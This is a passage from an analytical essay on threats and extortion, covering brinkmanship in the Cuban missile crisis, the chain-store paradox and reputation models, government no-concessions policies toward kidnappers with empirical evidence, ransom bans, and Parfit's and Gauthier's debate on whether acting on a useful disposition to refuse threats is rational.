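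Vague threats are harder to believe. Schelling points out that once a target has refused, both sides would like an excuse not to carry out the punishment, so the target will look for loopholes beforehand. A clear line makes the threat easier to believe, even if the line is somewhat arbitrary. Dividing a large punishment into small ones also helps. A donor is unlikely to end all its aid to a country over some misused funds, but it might well cut the aid a little each time funds are misused, and after a few cuts the country will believe the next threat. Similarly, landlords have found it easier to shut off a tenant's utilities than to threaten eviction by force.

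The remaining techniques change the target's beliefs without changing the threatener's real incentives. Alice might hint that somebody is paying her to ruin Bob, or pretend to think that pressing the button is free. She doesn't have to convince him, since a probability of 1/10 is enough. She might also act furious and indifferent to money, although Schelling thinks this is easiest for people who really are vengeful.

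Ellsberg titled one of his 1959 lectures "The Political Uses of Madness", and writers on foreign policy now discuss the "madman theory" of making threats. *Four Types of Madness* (2019) traces the recent interest in it to leaders such as Donald Trump, who has praised unpredictability in foreign policy, and Kim Jong-un. Richard Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that it would be good if the Soviet Union and North Vietnam thought he was out of control and might use nuclear weapons. Slantchev concludes that it didn't work. One possible reason is the assurance dilemma that Pauly described, since a target has little reason to trust a madman's promise to hold back if it complies.

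### Brinkmanship

Some punishments are so terrible for both sides that a threat to inflict them deliberately is hard to believe. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, but a nuclear war over that demand would have been a catastrophe for Americans too. In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) explain how a threatener can use brinkmanship to scale down such a threat until it is usable, by threatening a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. She has to create the risk in advance and give up control over whether the disaster happens, because if she kept control she would call it off.

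Suppose, for illustration, that each side would lose 100 in a war, the target would lose 5 by withdrawing, and the threatener would lose 10 by dropping the matter. The target's critical risk is 5 percent, so a 6 percent risk of war should be enough to make him withdraw. But the threatener thinks there is a one in five chance that he will defy her whatever she threatens. If she commits herself to certain war, her expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is worse than the 10 she would lose by giving up. If she commits herself to a 6 percent risk of war, her expected loss is 0.2 × (0.06 × 100 + 0.94 × 10), or about 3, assuming she still loses the 10 when he defies her and no war follows.

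President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October. The blockade was unlikely to start a nuclear war immediately, but neither he nor Khrushchev fully controlled what happened next. The American navy largely followed its standard procedures despite instructions to be gentler. On 27 October the crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo, which required the consent of three officers, and only two agreed. The longer Khrushchev waited, the more likely something like this was to go wrong. On 28 October he announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

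Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a game played over thirteen days. Each day, both sides choose whether to concede or defy. A side gains 1 if only the other concedes and loses 1 if it concedes alone. If both defy, disaster follows with a probability that rises each day. Each side knows how much it would lose in a disaster but not how much the other would lose, and any loss between 0 and 10 is equally likely. The sides that fear disaster most concede early, so a side still defying late in the crisis probably has less to lose from disaster.

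| Day in October 1962 | Chance of disaster that day if both defy | A side concedes if disaster would cost it more than | Chance that each remaining side concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 22 | 10% | 4.3 | 14% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.9 | 18% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.8 | 23% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.4 | 21% |
| 28 | 100% | 1.2 | 16% |

In the model, a crisis that reached 27 October had a 46 percent chance of ending in disaster that day. Dixit and colleagues put the risk over the whole crisis at 58 percent, but this doesn't follow from their other figures. The two sides would still be defying each other after 22 October only if each side's loss from disaster were below 4.3. The chance of that is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 19 percent, yet the reported total rises by 40 percentage points after that date. Multiplying out the daily figures gives a total of about 16 percent.

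The chances in the second column are guesses, as Dixit and colleagues acknowledge, and they are probably too high. On the day the blockade took effect, Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 percent. He presumably meant the chance over the whole crisis, but the model uses that number for a single day. With these inputs, two sides that defied each other from 16 to 27 October, as the real ones did, had only a 4 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Ellsberg, who worked on the crisis as a junior adviser, put the chance of war at the time between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He later learned how much control the leaders had been losing, and decided that his seniors' much higher estimates had been right.

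The model helps explain why both sides held out, since each could hope the other would give in first. It is less useful for measuring the danger. It also shows why the target of brinkmanship can't safely rely on backward induction. Bob can refuse because Alice would have to decide to press the button, and she wouldn't want to. Khrushchev couldn't rely on Kennedy's reluctance, since war might have started without Kennedy choosing it. The threatener also has to be able to remove the risk quickly once the target complies. Dixit and colleagues suggest that if the Soviets had doubted Kennedy's control over generals who wanted to attack anyway, they would have had nothing to gain by giving in.

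### The chain-store paradox

A threatener who expects to face many targets seems to have a simpler reason to punish, which is to frighten the others. Selten (1974) examines this reasoning through a story in *The Chain Store Paradox*. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town, one after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war, and later competitors see which it chose. The chain is the threatener, the price war is the punishment, and a competitor complies by staying out or refuses by entering.

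| What happens in a town | The store gets | The competitor gets |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The competitor enters and the store shares | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

Fighting the first few competitors who enter seems like the obvious choice for the store. Trockel (1986) calculates in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* that if the store fights seven of them and this keeps out the next nine, it earns 9 × 5 = 45 from those nine towns alone, compared with 40 from sharing in all 20 towns.

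Backward induction leads to the opposite conclusion. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten, so the store will share, and the competitor will enter. In the nineteenth, a price war couldn't change what happens in the twentieth, so the store will share there too. The same argument applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first, so every competitor enters and the store never fights. The number of towns makes no difference, as long as everyone knows which one is last. Shavell and Spier's blackmailer lost his victim's payments by the same reasoning.

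Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". He accepted the logic but thought explaining what people do would need a theory of limited rationality. The premises are demanding. Suppose the store has fought seven times, and the eighth competitor is deciding whether to enter. According to the theory, a rational store would never have fought. The competitor can conclude that the seven fights were mistakes that won't happen again, but he would be risking his business on that conclusion.

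### A small chance of a store that likes to fight

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) restored deterrence by dropping the premise that competitors know the store's payoffs. In their model, the store has a small chance of being "strong", meaning it does better by fighting than by sharing and so always fights. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the ordinary payoffs. The store knows which type it is, but competitors can only infer it from what they see.

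Suppose there is a 1/10 chance that the store is strong. A weak store that shares a market reveals that it is weak, because a strong one would have fought. Every later competitor will then enter, and the store will get 2 in each remaining town. If it fights instead, it gives up 2 in the current town, but competitors still can't rule out that it is strong, and it earns an extra 3 for each competitor it keeps out. With many towns left, a weak store clearly does better by fighting. The competitors can work this out too, so they stay out, and the store doesn't have to fight.

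Deterrence fails near the end. A competitor's critical risk is 1/2, since he gets 1 for certain by staying out and either 2 or 0 by entering. Kreps and Wilson show that, with n towns left, he stays out if the chance that the store is strong is above (1/2)<sup>n</sup>. With four towns left this threshold is 1/16, which is below the store's 1/10 chance of being strong, so he stays out. With three left it is 1/8, so he enters. The first 17 of Selten's 20 competitors therefore comply, even though the store is probably weak.

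A weak store then starts choosing at random whether to fight. When a competitor enters with three towns left, a weak store fights one time in three. Counting the strong store, the total chance of a price war there is 1/10 + (9/10 × 1/3) = 40 percent. If a war breaks out, the chance that the store is strong rises from 10 percent to 0.1/0.4 = 25 percent. The next competitor then faces exactly a 50 percent chance of a war and is indifferent between entering and staying out.

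With all 20 towns still to come, the threshold is (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. So even if the first competitor is almost certain that the store would lose money by fighting him, he can still do better by complying. Bob's reason for refusing, that punishing him would only make Alice poorer, is sound if he is the only person she will ever threaten, but probably not if he is the first of twenty and the others are watching.

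In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar conclusion without assuming that a store might prefer to fight. In the simplified version of their model that Trockel describes, competitors think there is a small chance that the store has no choice but to fight. A weak store that hasn't bound itself to fight can then profit because competitors think it might have.

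Trockel agrees that real competitors are rarely certain about a rival's payoffs, but he points out that this doesn't solve Selten's original puzzle, in which they are certain. His own solution changes the order of moves, so that the store chooses its response in each town before it knows whether the competitor will enter. Trockel argues that this changes nothing important, because the response matters only if the competitor enters. But the competitor no longer moves first, so he can't count on the store to reconsider after he has entered, and deterrence becomes an equilibrium that backward induction doesn't rule out. A defender of Selten could reply that a response the store can't revise is already a commitment, which the store in the original story lacks.

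It is hard to tell how people reason in the game by watching a store share a market, because the player running the store may have reasoned backwards from the last town or may simply like the equal split of 2 and 2. *Does Informational Equivalence Preserve Strategic Behavior?* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment on Trockel's version, designed to compare a theory based on equality with one based on deterrence.

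In all these models, each competitor makes only one decision and so has no reputation of its own. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single competitor who can enter repeatedly and whose payoffs the store doesn't know. Both sides may then fight at a loss, each hoping the other will give up first.

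## Refusing as a standing policy

Targets can have reputations too. A robber who has heard that one bank always pays and another never does will probably go to the first. The calculations for Bob and the teller left out this effect because they started after the threat had been made. To account for threats that are never made, we have to compare policies. A policy is a rule for responding to threats, which the target adopts before it knows whether anyone will threaten it.

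### The policy calculation

Suppose that in any year a threatener approaches a known complier with probability t<sub>C</sub> and a known refuser with probability t<sub>R</sub>. As before, complying costs c, the punishment costs L, and p is the chance of punishment after a refusal. If complying is safe, the expected yearly losses are:

- Policy of complying: t<sub>C</sub> × c
- Policy of refusing: t<sub>R</sub> × pL

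Refusing is the better policy when t<sub>R</sub> × pL is less than t<sub>C</sub> × c.

Suppose p is 0.5, with the teller's c of 20 and L of 100. Once the robber is at the counter, refusing has an expected loss of 50 and complying a loss of 20, so the teller should hand over the money. But refusing is still the better policy if refusers are threatened less than 40 percent (20/50) as often as compliers. If compliers have a 10 percent chance of a threat each year, they lose 2 a year on average. Refusers lose 1.5 if their chance is 3 percent and 2.5 if it is 5 percent.

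The 0.4 is the critical risk, 0.2, divided by p. If p is below the critical risk, this ratio is more than 1, and refusing is the better policy even if it deters nobody. If p is above the critical risk, refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents enough threats, and the worse the punishment, the more it has to prevent. With L at 10,000, refusers would have to receive fewer than one threat for every 250 that compliers receive.

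Earlier, c included the further threats that a payment encourages. Here t<sub>C</sub> already includes those, so c should be the cost of a single payment. If threateners punish compliers anyway with probability q, c becomes c + qL. With q at 0.1, a complier loses an average of 30 per threat, and refusers can receive up to 0.6 times as many threats as compliers before refusing becomes the worse policy.

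The probability of punishment, p, may also differ between the two policies. Suppose there are ten robbers. Eight only want money and would throw the acid after three in eight refusals. The other two enjoy hurting people and always throw it after a refusal, but leave quietly if they get the money. Across all ten, p is 0.5. If the bank becomes known for refusing, the eight go elsewhere and the two still come. Refusers then receive only 0.2 times as many threats as compliers, and if p were still 0.5, they would lose half as much. But both remaining robbers always punish refusal, so p is now 1. A complier loses 10 × 20 = 200 over ten robberies, and a refuser loses 2 × 100 = 200 over two, so refusing only breaks even.

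A policy of refusing prevents threats only if threateners know about it and respond to it, and the target keeps to it. A target that expects a series of threats can make its policy known by refusing the first one. For the teller, this adds 30 to his expected loss, but each later threat it prevents saves him the 20 he would have paid, so he comes out ahead if it prevents at least two.

Refusing is harder to justify if threateners can't tell targets apart. Suppose a town has 100 identical banks and robbers know only how often banks pay on average. A bank that starts refusing lowers that average by 1 percent, which might reduce robberies by about 1 percent at every bank, including itself. For refusing to be worthwhile, the bank needs a reduction of more than 60 percent. Each bank therefore does better by paying, even if all of them would do better by refusing together. *Factors of extortion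 scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good because everyone benefits from them and each agent would rather leave them to others.

### Governments that vow never to bargain

Several governments have publicly announced that they will not make concessions to hostage-takers. In March 1973, members of the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum, Sudan. Among other things, they demanded the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had assassinated Robert F. Kennedy. Asked about this at a press conference, President Nixon replied that the American government would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian a few hours later. Jenkins (2018) writes in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that Nixon's answer to one question then became general policy. The United States had mainly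 wanted to stop the countries where kidnappings took place from leaving it to solve the problem, and deterrence was not the original aim.

The usual argument for a vow to refuse is that people will stop taking hostages if they can't gain by it. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) uses a simple game to work out when a government would want to bind itself in this way. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) explains that the government in this model first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an attempt to take hostages is to fail. The terrorists then estimate their chances of seizing hostages and of getting what they demand, and they attack if they expect to gain.

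Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt to take hostages succeeds half the time. To the terrorists, a failed attempt is worth −40, holding hostages without a concession is worth 0, and having their demands met is worth 100. They will attack only if they think the government is more than 40 percent likely to give in, so a believable vow to refuse stops them. But if the publicity from holding hostages is worth 50 even when the government refuses, they expect to gain (0.5 × 50) − (0.5 × 40) = 5 from attacking a government that never gives in, and the vow doesn't deter them. Better security would deter them if it cut their chance of success to 40 percent, because they would then expect to lose 4.

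The government also has trouble keeping the vow, because it doesn't know in advance how much it will lose by refusing. Suppose it loses 40 by conceding, including the damage to its reputation, while it loses 15 by refusing when the hostage is a minor official and 90 when the hostages are a class of schoolchildren. It can make the vow sincerely, keep it for the official and break it for the children. Economists call such a plan time inconsistent, meaning that the planner will later prefer to depart from it. Terrorists who understand this have a reason to look for more valuable hostages.

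Governments have broken such vows. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. In 1985 and 1986, the Reagan administration secretly sent arms to Iran in exchange for American hostages in Lebanon. Jenkins adds that kidnappers took more people during the exchanges, which gave them a "bank account" of hostages to trade.

According to Lapan and Sandler, a vow to refuse is fully effective only if terrorists believe it, the government knows beforehand what refusing could cost, terrorists gain nothing except through concessions, and security is good enough to stop them from seizing anyone. Sandler and Arce think each condition is doubtful in practice. To make the vow hold, a government would need something like a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for officials who break it. A public announcement also commits the government, though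 less firmly, because it would lose credibility by giving in. These points don't settle whether a government should keep its vow if a kidnapping happens anyway.

### What kidnappers know, believe and want

Jenkins suggests three reasons why the American vow might not deter kidnappers. They might not know about it, they might not believe it, or they might not care.

A University of Maryland database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of these kidnappings and probably knew nothing of American policy. The kidnappers in another 118 cases have not been identified, but most seem to have been criminals who wanted cash. The vow covers only the government, and American families and employers have always been free to negotiate, so criminals could still seek ransom from them.

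Governments also have difficulty proving that they have refused. In 2014 an al-Qaeda affiliate in Syria released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after 22 months, after the government of Qatar negotiated for him. Everyone involved denied paying a ransom, but observers suspected a deal. Jenkins found that some terrorists even believed that successful rescues were disguised payments. Other governments have often made concessions to free Americans, sometimes with Washington's encouragement, so a kidnapper looking at past cases could reasonably conclude that Americans are worth money.

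Many terrorists want things that a government cannot deny them by vowing to refuse their demands, such as publicity, a shield against bombing or a higher standing than rival groups. Some make demands that they expect a government to reject, so that they can blame it when they kill the hostage. A reputation for refusing may even appeal to such a group.

Refusal can also shift threats to other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, the country's guerrillas began targeting companies, which paid. Their demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By comparison, the Tupamaros, a guerrilla group in neighbouring Uruguay, had to rob about 30 banks to raise $1 million. The policy may still have worked for the Argentine government, since t<sub>R</sub> fell for its own officials.

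### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The early cases from South America give mixed evidence. In September 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. Over the next 15 months guerrillas kidnapped a Japanese consul general, a German ambassador and a Swiss ambassador, and the number of prisoners exchanged rose to 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss. This looks like what the policy argument predicts for a government known to comply. But Uruguay refused to release prisoners, and kidnappings continued there too. Kidnappings had declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, after the authorities broke up the groups responsible. Jenkins concludes that what happens to the kidnappers matters more than the policy on concessions. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, but kidnapping for ransom is uncommon because the police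 usually catch the kidnappers.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. They included 225 Americans and 137 Britons, whose governments refuse concessions, and 148 Italians and 143 French citizens, whose governments reportedly pay. New America found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken, and attributed most kidnappings to general instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

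These counts are weak evidence against deterrence, because t<sub>R</sub> and t<sub>C</sub> are rates and the counts don't account for how many people of each nationality were within a kidnapper's reach. If four times as many Americans as French citizens were in dangerous places, each American faced about 0.39 times the French risk, and the vow could have been a strong deterrent. If the numbers were equal, Americans faced a higher risk than the French. Exposure also changes over time. The Africanists' *Kidnapping in the Sahel has become an industry* describes how jihadists there turned to kidnapping local people after most foreigners left. A fall in kidnappings of Europeans in the region would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of European policies.

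One way around this problem is to follow the same countries over time. In 2012 David Cohen, an official at the U.S. Treasury, said that hostage-takers seemed to prefer not to take Americans or Britons because they knew they would not get a ransom. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) tested this with a statistical model in which the underlying rate of kidnapping can change abruptly at certain dates. It compared three overlapping groups: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay. For 2001–2013, it estimated that concessions to kidnappers encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group. For 1978–2013, the range was 26 to 57 percent. An earlier study by Brandt and Sandler, cited in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and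 Vannini, 2012), estimated that each concession leads to two or three further abductions.

This is the best evidence that threateners respond to concessions, but it also has confounders. Al-Qaeda's affiliates did much of their kidnapping in former French North Africa, where, Jenkins points out, continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. The affiliates' growing strength might explain both their success in getting ransoms and the rise in their kidnappings. The countries also differed less in practice than in their stated policies. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers obtained concessions in 10.7 percent of cases involving Americans and 23.8 percent of those involving citizens of the ten paying countries.

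In a 2015 study of jihadist kidnappings for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found little sign that kidnappers chose victims by nationality. Most seemed to take whoever was available. If so, American refusals make kidnapping less profitable in general, and every nationality shares the benefit, as with the 100 identical banks. The comparison between countries would not show this benefit even if it were large.

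A survey of research at Good Authority, a political science site, describes the same split. Several think-tank reports have found that no-concessions policies don't deter hostage-taking, while a small amount of academic work suggests that concessions encourage it. These findings are compatible, because kidnappers may ignore a promise not to pay but still be drawn to kidnap again by a large ransom.

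### What refusing costs the hostages

The inequality also depends on p, for which the evidence is clearer. According to New America, 81 percent of hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain) held by jihadists went free, compared with 33 percent of Britons and 25 percent of Americans. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist captors executed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of other Westerners.

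We can use these figures to compare the two policies, counting only hostages' lives. Suppose a country that makes concessions suffers 100 kidnappings, and 12 of the hostages die. On Brandt and colleagues' estimates for the same period, a country that refuses would suffer between 53 and 61. If 47 percent of those hostages die, it loses 25 to 29 people, more than twice as many. On these figures, refusing would save lives only if it cut kidnappings by about three quarters, and even the study most favourable to deterrence doesn't find an effect that large.

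The calculation is rough, and it probably makes refusal look worse than it is. Jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans, whose country was bombing them, so the vow explains only part of the gap. If refusing raised the death rate from 12 percent to less than about 20 percent, it would save lives on balance. Britain had the same policy toward all kidnappers, yet jihadists killed 32 percent of their British hostages and other kidnappers killed 6 percent. This comparison only partly tests the effect of hostility, because other kidnappers often got ransoms from private sources.

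France gives some evidence from within a single country. In 2010 it resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostages whose deaths New America recorded, 12 died after the first of those rescue attempts. Some of these hostages died in rescues or in reprisals for them, so the deaths don't show the effect of refusing to pay alone.

Kidnappers can also spend ransoms on further attacks, which a count of hostages alone leaves out. Insight Threat Intel's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a 2025 study of West Africa by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga, who found that ransom payments led to more terrorism in some cases. If a ransom pays for an attack that kills ten people, those deaths belong in c. A government that cares about them has a stronger reason to refuse than the hostage's family does, and it may reasonably refuse even if its vow deters no kidnappers.

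### Extortion in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid many of these confounders by controlling how the threatener behaves. They have mostly used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide in each round whether to cooperate. Each player earns more in that round by not cooperating, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for this game that amount to extortion. The extortioner cooperates just often enough that the other player earns more by cooperating, but takes most of the gains itself. It never announces a threat, but the other player can learn from experience that refusing to cooperate costs her money.

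Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tried this in 2014 by matching people with computer programs that played either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortioners earned more than the people they played against, but less than the generous programs. People refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the extortioner's by more. Refusing lost the players money because it couldn't change the program's behaviour, but an extortioner that could learn from the results would have had good reason to become more generous.

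In 2016 Zhijian Wang and colleagues ran a longer experiment and told the participants that they were playing against a computer. People eventually cooperated with the extortioner about as often as with the generous program, and extortion earned more than generosity. This fits the policy argument, under which a target has no reason to build a reputation with a threatener that can't respond to it. But the longer experiment also gave participants more time to learn, which may explain the result instead. The threateners in both experiments followed fixed strategies, so neither experiment measured how much a reputation for refusing reduces threats.

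### Laws against paying

Under a law against paying ransoms, a third party punishes compliance. If the teller expected a penalty worth more than 30 for handing over the money, he would lose more than 50 by complying, so he would refuse. A ban could also solve the problem of the 100 identical banks, because robbers would no longer need to know which of them paid. By the same inequality, the ban benefits the banks as a group if it reduces robberies to less than 40% of their previous number, although any bank that still meets a robber expects to lose 50 instead of 20.

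Families of kidnap victims are harder to deter than banks, since few penalties would seem worse to them than losing a child. Italy instead tried to make payment impossible, much as banks did with the locks that tellers couldn't override. A law of March 1991 required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and the victim's close family, which had previously been left to magistrates' discretion. The law also restricted insurance against kidnapping.

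Kidnappings in Italy did nearly disappear, but most of the decline came before the 1991 law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, counted an average of 46 kidnappings a year across Italy from 1974 to 1984 and about ten a year from 1985 to 1994. Over the same years, drug trafficking became more attractive to the gangs, the police improved their methods and coordination, convicted kidnappers lost prison privileges, and officers killed an entire gang at Luino before it could carry out a planned abduction. Barbieri and Mete conclude that the law explains little by itself.

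The kidnapping of Cesare Casella shows why payments are hard to stop. Kidnappers seized him in Pavia in January 1988, and his family paid one billion lire that August. The kidnappers called the money a first instalment and demanded more. The magistrate in charge froze the relatives' bank accounts, although the law did not yet require it. Casella escaped in January 1990, after 743 days. Barbieri and Mete report that freezing a family's assets often destroyed its trust in the magistrate and led it to look for other ways to pay. They also think it very likely that ransoms continued after 1991, some from secret state funds, so the state was probably breaking the rule it imposed on families.

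Detotto and colleagues examined how the law affected the length of kidnappings in Sardinia, using data on 134 victims who survived abductions between 1960 and 2010. Only about 17 of them were taken after the law came into force. The first analysis found no significant effect. After accounting for a trend towards longer kidnappings over time, the researchers found that a kidnapping was about three times as likely to end on any given day after the law. Kidnappings of four days or less became more common, perhaps because both sides wanted to finish before the authorities could act. Others became very long, possibly because families needed time to collect money in secret. The data include only kidnappings that took place, so they don't measure how many the law prevented.

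Vannini, Detotto and McCannon conclude in *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019) that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but may have unintended effects on deaths and on the length of captivity. Jenkins is more doubtful about outright bans and found that those tried in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect. He also warns that a ban may drive negotiations underground. If families stop reporting kidnappings, the police will catch fewer kidnappers, and the risk of capture seems to be what deters kidnappers most.

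The United States has never had a general ban on private ransom payments. Officials warned at least two families of hostages in Syria that paying the Islamic State could count as material support for terrorism, but in June 2015 President Obama said the government would not prosecute families for paying. A kidnapper may therefore expect the authorities not to enforce a penalty even where the law provides one.

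Public bodies are easier to bind to a policy of refusal than families are, and their accounts are much easier to inspect, which should make refusal easier to verify. Several governments have tried this with ransomware, software that criminals use to lock an organisation's files until it pays. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 barred state agencies and local governments from paying. In July 2025 the British government said it would introduce a similar ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. But a partial ban protects these organisations only if attackers can tell which victims it covers and choose their targets accordingly. Attackers who scan the internet for any vulnerable computer will still hit public bodies, which will then have to recover without paying. More selective attackers may move on to private companies, as Argentina's guerrillas did.

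## Whether a useful disposition makes refusal rational

A bank with a reputation for refusing may see far fewer robbers, but a robber who doesn't know its reputation can still walk in. Suppose the teller is sure that this robber will throw the acid if he refuses, and that nobody else will ever learn what he did. Refusing can no longer prevent the threat, and it won't deter anyone in future. The policy may still have been worth adopting, by the calculation in the previous section, but does that make it rational to refuse now?

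Philosophers usually discuss this question in terms of dispositions, which are settled tendencies to act in a certain way. An agent may be unable to drop a disposition as soon as it becomes inconvenient. We can ask whether it is rational to acquire a disposition, to keep it, and to act on it. Much of the debate is about whether acting on a disposition must be rational if acquiring it was.

### The bomb and the coconut

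In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit answers with a story he first told in 1984. Two men live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb that could blow up the island. He turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. By repeatedly threatening to explode the bomb, he makes the other man his slave.

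The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who refuses every threat whatever the consequences. The bomber can see this change and stops making threats, because any threat would now fail and he would then blow them both up. But one day the bomber forgets and threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut, and the threat-ignorer knows that he means it.

Suppose that freedom is worth 100 to the slave, slavery 10 and death 0, and that the bomber has a 1 percent chance of forgetting. Becoming a threat-ignorer has an expected utility of 0.99 × 100 = 99, compared with 10 for remaining a slave, so the slave should make the change. Once the bomber has forgotten, refusing is worth 0, while handing over the coconut is worth at least 10, even if it leads back to slavery. Parfit then adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he gives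 up the coconut, and his choice is between 0 and nearly 100. Parfit concludes that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but that it is irrational to refuse the coconut.

Parfit assumes that only a disposition without exceptions would have done the man as much good. This is because, if the man were disposed to refuse every threat except a disastrous one, the bomber could see that exception and would threaten disaster every time.

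Once the threat has arrived, however, the man would do better to lose the disposition if he could. He may be unable to lose it, and so unable to hand over the coconut. Parfit accepts that this inability may protect the man from some kinds of criticism, but denies that it makes the refusal rational, because only his own disposition is stopping him.

### Gauthier's argument

Parfit was arguing against David Gauthier, who wanted to show that it is rational to keep agreements even when breaking them would benefit you more. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. The neighbour knows this and doesn't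 help him. If the first farmer were the kind of person who returns help, and his neighbour could tell, they would both be better off.

Gauthier's general argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A rational person aims for her life to go as well as possible.
2. How well it goes depends partly on what other people expect her to do, and therefore on her dispositions as well as her acts.
3. Other people can often tell what her dispositions are, so she can't rely on faking a useful one.
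4. If she always chooses the act with the best consequences from then on, she will sometimes do worse than someone with a different disposition.
5. A disposition is rational if having it makes her life go best.
6. An act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.

It follows that an act can be rational even though the agent knows that another act would be better for her. Gauthier's 1994 paper applies the same basic argument to ways of deliberating instead of dispositions. Parfit can accept nearly all of it, including the advice to acquire useful dispositions. He rejects the final premise, that acts inherit their rationality from the dispositions behind them. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) calls this premise the Inheritance Principle.

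Gauthier defends this premise with a puzzle devised by Gregory Kavka. A rich man will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that will make you ill for a day. He is very good at detecting intentions, and he will pay before the time comes to drink. By morning, drinking can only make you ill, so Kavka thought it couldn't be rational. But if you know that you are rational and that drinking would be irrational, you can't intend to drink, so you don't get the million.

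Gauthier points out that you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth set to deliver the toxin at eight, if that would convince the rich man. Deciding to drink would earn the same money without the uncomfortable night. He concludes that drinking is rational. An opponent can agree that it would be useful to be someone who drinks and still think that drinking the toxin is a mistake.

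The same disagreement arises in the coconut case. If the Inheritance Principle is correct, the threat-ignorer's refusal is rational because it was rational to become a threat-ignorer. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, even though the man dies.

### Three versions of the principle

Gauthier later revised the principle, and Parfit tests three versions of it. Each sets a different condition for when it is rational to act on a disposition. On the reasonable-acquisition version, the agent need only have had good reason, when he acquired the disposition, to expect it to benefit him. On the overall-benefit version, he must still have reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. On the current-benefit version, he must have reason to believe that having it is making his life go better now.

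| Version | Is it rational to refuse the coconut? | Is it rational if the disposition once saved his life? | Are the drugged man's acts rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable acquisition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overall benefit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Current benefit | No | No | Yes |

The original island case counts against the reasonable-acquisition version, since the man had excellent reasons for becoming a threat-ignorer. Gauthier moved to the overall-benefit version to avoid this result. The man now knows that his disposition is about to kill him, so he no longer has reason to think that acquiring it made his life go better.

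Parfit then supposes that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying an order that proved fatal. His life has gone better with the disposition than without it, even if he dies today. The overall-benefit version therefore implies that it is rational to refuse the demand for the coconut and die just before the rescue. Parfit sees some appeal in keeping a promise after one has gained from being trustworthy, but little in dying over a coconut because ignoring threats was once useful.

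The current-benefit version handles this case correctly, because the disposition has become disastrous. But this version weakens Gauthier's defence of keeping agreements. The farmer benefits from being trustworthy while his neighbour is deciding whether to help. When the farmer has to return the help, being trustworthy only disadvantages him. If he could lose the disposition just long enough to leave for Florida, the current-benefit version would give him no reason to stay and help.

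Parfit thinks even this version is too generous, and he illustrates why with a case named after Schelling. A robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Opening it might not save them, since the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him and he can't call the police, so the robber has little reason to stay or kill anyone. Before the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

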